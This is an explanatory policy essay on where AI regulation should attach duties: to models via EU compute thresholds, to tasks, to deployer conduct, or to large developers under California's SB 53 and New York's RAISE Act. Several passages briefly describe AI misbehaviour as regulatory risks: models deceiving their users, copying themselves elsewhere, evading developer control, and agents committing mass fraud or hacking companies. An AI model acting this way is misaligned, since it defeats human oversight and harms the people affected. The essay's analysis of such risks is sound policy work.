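# Should AI risk attach to the model, the task or the deployer's conduct?

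## Three places to attach a legal duty

A law that regulates artificial intelligence needs a trigger, a fact that puts a duty on somebody. Legislators have had to choose many triggers recently. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Most triggers attach to the model, the task or someone's conduct. A model rule applies because of what the underlying AI model is, usually how much computation its developer used to train it. A task rule applies because of the job someone gives the AI, such as ranking job applicants. A conduct rule applies because of how a person or organisation behaves, whichever tool they use. Fraud law and the professional rules for doctors and lawyers are examples of conduct rules.

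Suppose a woman manages a small firm in the EU and pays for a general-purpose chatbot. In the morning she asks it to draft a letter to a supplier. After lunch she pastes in a CV and asks whether the applicant deserves an interview. That evening, at home, she has chest pain and asks the chatbot whether to worry.

A model rule applies to all of this or to none of it. The company that trained the model has to meet the rule's duties, and most of them were due before she typed anything. According to a summary by the policy group Aspen Digital, the duties for the most capable models in the EU include assessing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model. Using a smaller model for the CV or the chest pain would not bring it under such a rule.

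A task rule applies to the CV. Sifting job applications is a high-risk use in the EU even if a human makes the final choice, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), though the duties for high-risk uses start only on 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The letter triggers no such duty. The chest pain may not trigger one either, because EU classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider states for it, and the provider of a general chatbot need not offer it as a doctor.

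A conduct rule depends on facts that have little to do with the chatbot. If the firm turns the applicant down because of her ethnicity, it has broken discrimination law, whether the idea came from the chatbot or the manager. If the letter contains a lie meant to get money out of the supplier, that is fraud. A conduct rule does little for the chest pain question, since the manager is asking for herself. If her doctor had asked the chatbot the same question and passed on the answer, the doctor's professional duties would cover it.

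### Models, systems and the people behind them

Lawyers increasingly have to distinguish AI models from AI systems, though the word "chatbot" covers both. A model consists of its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and the architecture that arranges them. A system is a product built on one or more models, with an interface and usually filters, tools and standing instructions. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which proposes similar definitions. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which describe a model only as part of a system. Such definitions are an awkward basis for a law that gives model makers and system makers different duties.

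Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the underlying model, because parts they had added to the model had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority faced a harder problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures, but these changed the system, and Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have stayed in the model.

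The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also distinguishes providers from deployers. *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or organisation using an AI system "under its authority". In its non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025), the Commission explains that having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. The deployer in the example is therefore the firm, not the manager, because employees who act within their employer's procedures and under its control do not count as deployers.

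A firm can be both provider and deployer, for example when it builds its own screening tool and then uses it. A firm that puts its brand on someone else's high-risk system also takes on a provider's duties.

When the manager asks about her chest pain at home, there is no deployer, because the definition excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The deployer's duties suggest a reason for this exclusion. According to Data Protection Report, they include telling people about the use of AI in decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee the system, and it is hard to see what either duty would mean for a person asking about her own health.

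According to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on the Act's transparency rules say that the exclusion lifts only the user's duties and leaves the provider's in place. The exclusion also doesn't protect a private person who publishes a deep fake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) that can affect matters of public interest. A private person can still use an AI tool to do a lot of harm that has nothing to do with public interest, and responsibility for that harm falls mostly under criminal and civil law, which are conduct rules.

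### For and against the model as trigger

A model rule is attractive because it applies early and to few firms. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a small number of companies build the most capable systems, so a government can keep track of them without hiring many new officials. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who has argued against model thresholds, which makes his concession more persuasive. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that perhaps five to ten companies in the United States build such systems.

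Some dangers would arise during training. If a model learns to deceive the people it works for, the manager in the example cannot detect or fix this, and she may be the one it deceives. A rule about her use of the chatbot would come too late. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) rejected a plan to leave airline AI to airline regulators, medical AI to medical regulators and so on for a similar reason: a general-purpose model can go wrong in all of those fields at once, or in ways not specific to any of them.

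Critics answer that computation is a bad measure of danger and getting worse. The usual example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more computing time to work on each question, and a far smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many of the leading models of the day at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, because so much of its ability came from computation that would not have counted toward the threshold.

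Training computation is also hard to count. Developers now train models partly on text that other models generate, and two states could easily differ on whether to count the computation used to generate it, or on how to count a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. The same model could then be covered in one state and exempt in the other. And as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more firms that are nowhere near the leading edge.

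A legislator might skip the proxy and make the dangerous property itself the trigger, so that duties begin when, for example, a model can deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse, because it would reward developers for not looking for that property. They propose an entity-based rule instead, triggered by some feature of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. California and New York now have rules for large developers that also depend partly on company size.

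In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay whose argument would hold even if a model's capabilities could be measured perfectly. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email itself is ordinary, mentioning a deadline and asking the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. To be sure the model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it writing emails altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious sites.

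This argument is strong for misuse, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's main subject. Even there they allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They set aside the problem of people relying too heavily on flawed medical or legal advice, and said that studying the model makes sense for it. The manager's evening question is such a case. If the chatbot tells her that her chest pain is indigestion when she is having a heart attack, an email scanner can't prevent the harm.

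The essay is also dated in one respect. It describes a person who takes a model's output and misuses it elsewhere, but an AI agent that writes the email, builds the page and sends the link has most of the context that the model lacks in the phishing example. Cullen O'Keefe's reply of May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, seems right that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. O'Keefe called this the "boring bottom line". That conclusion is hard to turn into law because it leaves open which safeguards go where.

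### For and against regulating use

People who reject model rules usually say that governments should regulate use, as in the February 2026 IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. But "regulating use" can mean a task rule, such as requiring employers to assess a hiring tool before using it, or a conduct rule, such as a law against fraud that prosecutors enforce after the fact. The two have different strengths and fail in different ways.

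The best argument for a task rule is that it places the duty where harm can occur. Safety engineers have long worked this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The manager's letter and her CV question may go to the same model, but only the CV question can lead to a stranger being denied a job. A task rule requires extra care for that question. It also covers older, narrower software that does the same job but falls below any computation threshold.

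The weakness of attaching the duty to the task is that somebody has to list the dangerous tasks in advance and say where each one stops. In early 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions about things like jobs, insurance and loans. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it covered small steps leading to the final one. Suppose an employer advertises a vacancy on social media. The platform's algorithm affects who sees the advert, so on a literal reading the employer needs an impact assessment to post it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who give this example, admit that a sensible judge might reject that reading, but they argue that employers would have had to count on it.

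Ball extends the complaint to rules that require paperwork before any harm has happened, arguing that they spread the cost to firms throughout the economy, even though existing law already gives most of them reasons to be careful. This seems a fair criticism of a bill drafted like the Texas one. It is weaker against a short, clearly defined list of uses, and Ball grants that some uses merit an assessment in advance.

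A conduct rule needs neither a list nor a definition of AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the question, makes the case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Someone who hurts a person with a hammer is held responsible, it argues, but no legislature writes special rules for making hammers. A May 2026 commentary in Fortune also compares AI with human activity but would require more. Nobody can test a model in advance against every tool it will use, since some of those tools do not exist yet, so the commentary proposes supervising AI continuously, with rules like those for driving or practising medicine.

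The problem with the hammer comparison is scale. Ball imagines an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law punishes only the fraudster, the police get 10,000 cases, taxpayers pay for them, and the company whose model made the frauds possible may have no duty to do anything. Nobody can commit crimes that fast with a hammer, and a hammer maker can't see what its customers are doing, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers often can. The objection is to relying only on after-the-fact enforcement, which Ball still expects to remain the main way of policing illegal uses.

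So of Ball's two complaints about use-based rules, the burden is a problem for task rules and the lateness is a problem for conduct rules. A government that replaces task rules with conduct rules to avoid the burden takes on the problem of lateness.

Curl and Rozenshtein offer the most usable principle for choosing, which is to aim the rule at the actor best placed to prevent the particular harm. They add that most choices involve trade-offs. In the example, the principle gives a different answer each time. Only the firm knows how much weight it gave the chatbot's opinion of the CV. Only the provider can do much about bad advice on chest pain given to a woman alone at home. For the letter, there may be no one worth regulating. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that nobody yet had a good account of who should pay when a person misuses a model. They also thought that developers ought morally to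 bear some of the cost, though the law had no way to make them.

Real cases are a better test than general arguments, which can go on for a long time. For any rule and incident, we can ask what the trigger covered, what it missed, and who was ultimately responsible.

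## The EU's training-compute threshold for general-purpose models

One chapter of the EU's AI Act is a model rule for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind the manager's chatbot. Its requirements depend largely on how much computation the developer used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Above roughly 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates language usually counts as general-purpose, and its provider's duties are mostly paperwork. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and its provider must look for dangers and reduce them.

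Only the higher threshold is in the Act. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which alone enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, has said it will follow them.

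### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fit into many different products. Models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market fall outside the definition. In the Commission's view, a model that a company keeps in-house can still count as on the market if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if the model's use affects people's rights.

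Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the Commission proposed a simpler test. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with about one billion parameters typically takes that much compute, and the Act's preamble treats that size as a sign of generality.

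A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech into text passes the test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. A model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well.

Even among small models, one with fewer parameters can take more computation to train than one with more. The guidelines describe eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each. The largest has 3.8 billion, but it falls below the threshold because its training took only 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3×10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

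Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip the first two unless the model carries systemic risk. The rules apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU. They put no duty on the manager's firm, which only uses the product.

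### Crossing 10^25

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. The notification can therefore arrive before the model exists. In it, the provider states the amount of computation to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure.

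The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception, most obviously because it isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to support this with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It reasons that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, and that safeguards are among the provider's duties anyway. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

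The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. As the leading models improve, the provider of a model just above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model has fallen behind. The Commission can therefore exempt smaller models one at a time without changing the threshold, although each provider has to apply and prove its case.

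The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a smaller model may pose systemic risk through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, meaning the tools and software around it. Six months after designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but the provider must give new reasons.

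### Counting the computation

For a large language model of the usual type, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The approximation gives 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13), or 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. A second company trains a model with 40 billion parameters on the same text. This takes 3.6×10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply, though the model is still general-purpose. The second company would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the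 threshold at that size.

The other accepted method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes they run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

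Estimates of training compute may be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a model honestly estimated at 8×10^24 floating-point operations could have used 1.04×10^25, which is above the threshold. This uncertainty about models near the threshold is awkward for a rule that relies on a single number.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. The general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities before release, including later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The Commission has settled some of the disputes that critics of compute thresholds predicted. If a developer trains on non-public text written by another model, the computation used to write it counts. If the other model produces 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Computation used to write text that is already public doesn't count, and neither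 does computation for safety tests or failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

More surprisingly, when a developer uses distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, the computation that went into training the larger model doesn't count. Suppose the second company in the example pays for access to the 400-billion-parameter model and has it write two trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.6×10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total rises to 5.2×10^24 FLOP, still about half of the threshold, though it may have learned a good deal from a model well over the threshold.

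### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take somebody else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without becoming a provider under this test. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original training compute, the limit in this example is stricter, at one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24.

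The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the test today and calls it forward-looking. The test is also a poor guide to danger. In *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern AI in use, Ansari (2026) finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards. A modifier who does this has arguably changed the model's systemic risk, one of the changes the Commission cares about, but may have used far less than a third of the original computation. The Commission could still treat that modifier as a provider, since the one-third test is only an indication, but the modifier would have little reason to expect it.

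A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. Its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

### What the provider then owes

A provider has to evaluate the model, assess systemic risks and reduce those it finds, report serious incidents, and secure the model. These duties apply for as long as the model exists. Reportable incidents include cyberattacks and cases where somebody steals the model's parameters or the model copies itself elsewhere.

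The Act says little about how to do any of this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter asks them to assess, among other things, whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must also assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people who do these jobs must have enough money, staff, information and computing power.

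A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information. Signing can reduce a fine, but it doesn't give a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. According to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write a standard for general-purpose models.

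### How good a proxy is training computation?

The European Commission itself calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One imperfection is that the threshold is fixed while the industry's training runs grow. Belfield (2024) argues for compute-based rules in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and puts the training of GPT-4 at 2×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so at least one model was over the threshold more than a year before the Act came into force.

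Ansari's companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reports that the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. If that pace had continued from GPT-4, the largest models of late 2026 would have used more than 3×10^27 FLOP, over 300 times the threshold. This is an extrapolation and not a count of models, but it suggests that the threshold now covers many models far behind the leading edge. One proposal that Ansari cites would raise it to 10^26, the number that California and New York use. By the same extrapolation, leading models passed that level in 2024.

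Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Larger training runs could justify a higher threshold, but better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below 10^25 floating-point operations or any other fixed number. Raising the threshold would exclude models that have fallen behind, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones.

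Computation at the time of use weakens the link further, as it did with o1-mini. Besides letting a model reason for longer, a company can have it write many answers and pick the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that a system trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match the ability of one trained with 10^26 if it uses more computation when it answers. The paper offers this hundredfold gap as an illustration and does not measure it. None of the three threshold regimes that Ansari compares, those of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, attaches a duty to computation at the time of use.

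Under the EU's counting rules, the computation a model uses to write an answer counts toward a new model's total if the developer uses the answer as private training data for the new model but, oddly, doesn't count toward any model's total if the model writes the same answer for a customer.

The EU counts training after the main run, but it gives every operation the same weight, whether the developer uses it on raw web text or on teaching the model to solve problems step by step. If the later training adds more ability per operation, as o1-mini suggests it can, two models with equal totals may differ a lot in what they can do. The count also leaves out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers during this stage.

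Ansari concludes that training computation no longer determines capability at the frontier. This is right if taken literally, since other things clearly matter too. But that doesn't make training computation uninformative, and Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening.

### ESM3, a model the rule misses

Unlike the language models discussed so far, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 family of models works with proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, its shape or words describing its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and test thousands of variants on a computer, but the same ability could help someone design a biological weapon.

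In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) went through the seven steps from wanting to carry out a biological attack to releasing the agent. They judged, without experimental evidence, that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that other researchers think biological models are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. But the Act's preamble mentions this sort of danger when it describes systemic risk.

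ESM3 nevertheless seems to fall outside the rule. A model has to be general-purpose before it can carry systemic risk, and the Commission's test for that depends on whether the model generates language, images or video, while ESM3 generates proteins. It performs many tasks, but all of them are in biology, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. The closest example in the guidelines is a model of weather or physical systems, which the Commission places outside the rule.

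Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07×10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's lower threshold. But they also report 771 billion training tokens, and 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion is only about 6.5×10^21. The 1.07×10^24 figure probably belongs to the biggest ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters and for which the same formula gives 4.5×10^23. If so, the smallest version fails the Commission's test on computation as well as on language. Anybody can download the smallest version, while the two larger ones are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

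The Act can be read more broadly than the guidelines suggest. A model that fails the Commission's test can still be general-purpose in exceptional cases, and the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk explicitly mention biological sequences. The first remedy Qureshi and colleagues discuss is therefore for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. They also discuss rewriting the guidelines, amending the Act so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using other laws, such as export controls. They favour designation together with new guidelines, which seems sensible because the Commission can do both without new legislation.

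Designation would come late for the smallest ESM3. The typical safeguard for such a model is to limit who can use it, but EvolutionaryScale can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. A rule for open models helps most if it applies before release, and the Commission is unlikely to make a case-by-case decision that early.

### The case for a first filter

Defenders of the threshold accept most of these criticisms. Belfield agrees that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen. Before training starts, they know roughly how much computation they will use. Authorities can therefore use the threshold as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then assess what those models can do.

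The threshold also spares smaller developers. A company that can pay for one of the largest training runs can pay for safety tests, which cost a small fraction as much. Belfield assumed that the threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few systems, and that more computation would continue to produce better models. Belfield wrote that compute-based rules would be much harder to justify if more computation stopped producing better models.

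This is a good defence of having a threshold, but it doesn't show that 10^25 is still the right one. If the threshold captures a model it shouldn't, the harm is modest because the provider can contest the result. If it misses a model it should capture, such as ESM3 or a small model that reasons for a long time, the provider has no duty to tell anyone, and the Commission has to notice the model itself. The threshold therefore depends on how closely the Commission watches models below it.

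The threshold also depends on honest figures from the companies whose models exceed it. According to Ansari's chip study, no jurisdiction with a compute threshold has an independent technical way to check the numbers that companies report. Cloud companies' billing records may already provide a partial check, because they show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and the Commission's hardware formula uses the same quantities. The records would not cover a developer that trains on its own machines.

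### The AI Office since August 2026

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained enforcement powers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

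The Office used these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the Office's approach very cooperative before August. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it hear about models that fall below the threshold.

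The enforcement staff is small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new team at 38. The staff have to supervise some of the richest companies in the world and also look out for models like ESM3.

The Commission could open its first formal investigations in December over AI agents that hacked other companies, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Lawyers already disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

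## California's and New York's rules for large AI developers

California and New York both regulate AI developers according to how much computation they used to train a model and how much revenue they earn. Developers above both thresholds must publish a safety plan and follow it, while those above only the computation threshold have fairly few obligations. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

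### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate large AI developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill's tests of training compute and training cost both applied to individual models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer that met them would have had to submit a plan for preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sued for damages if it failed to do so.

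After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose how they manage risk and others check. The group considered thresholds imperfect but necessary, preferred to combine training compute with other measures, and advised lawmakers to be ready to replace both the number and the measure itself as the technology changes.

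Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow these recommendations. The bill did not restore the duty of reasonable care. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

### What each test triggers

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

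Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who work on safety incidents for reporting a serious danger.

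The heavier duties depend on revenue. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it prevents theft of unreleased models. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

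The rules define "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

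The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers have duties but face no fine for breaching them, although employees can still sue over retaliation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the large category. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

SB 53 also sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can punish a company for failing to follow its framework, but not for weakening it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past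 two years.

### New York's version

New York's legislature first chose a different test for which companies to cover. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill passed in June 2025 covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train such models. A model could count as a frontier model through its own training or because its developer had distilled it from one.

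Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

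The two laws now share their definitions and most of their duties. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the regulator agrees to |
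| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets that office add reporting requirements by regulation. This power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could extend the law's disclosure duties without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

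### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based rules in July 2025, before either governor had signed a bill. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such rules are meant to cover.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with o1-mini, a small model that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding, and they thought it unlikely that o3-mini had crossed 10^26 operations either. Caputo (2025) had warned earlier that year that rules based on compute would become less effective as developers relied less on ever larger main training runs.

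A legislature that keeps the compute test has to define training compute. The EU has settled some of the disputes, such as whether computation used to generate private synthetic data counts, but Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder ones, such as how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. If all of that later computation counts as training, almost any popular model will eventually cross the threshold, but if none of it counts, a model could become much more capable without its training compute total changing.

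Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a second model with only 10^25 operations. Should the second model be covered because the first helped invent its design, even if human researchers did half the work? SB 53 counts the original training run and any later "material modifications" by the developer. That probably includes at least some learning after release, but not the invention of the design. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just under the compute threshold, and regulators would have to audit training runs to catch them.

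Even a perfect measure would miss dangers that don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that a company guarded badly. An unvetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop them from taking risks.

Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A developer that owns both could create a serious risk by connecting them, though the weaker one might be far below any threshold. A system of several hundred small models working in parallel could pose the same problem.

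Internal use is probably the strongest example in the case for placing duties on the company. A company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other software, strategies and staff. A duty that begins at release would come too late, and lawmakers would have to anticipate this use to cover it with a duty on users. A duty on the company can require it to report what it is doing with its most capable models.

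Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with two older kinds of regulation. Drug regulators approve individual products, since a pill usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. Bank regulators supervise the whole firm, since a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing and running what they sell. A company-wide rule also avoids having to decide when an updated model is a new one, because the developer can report at regular intervals instead.

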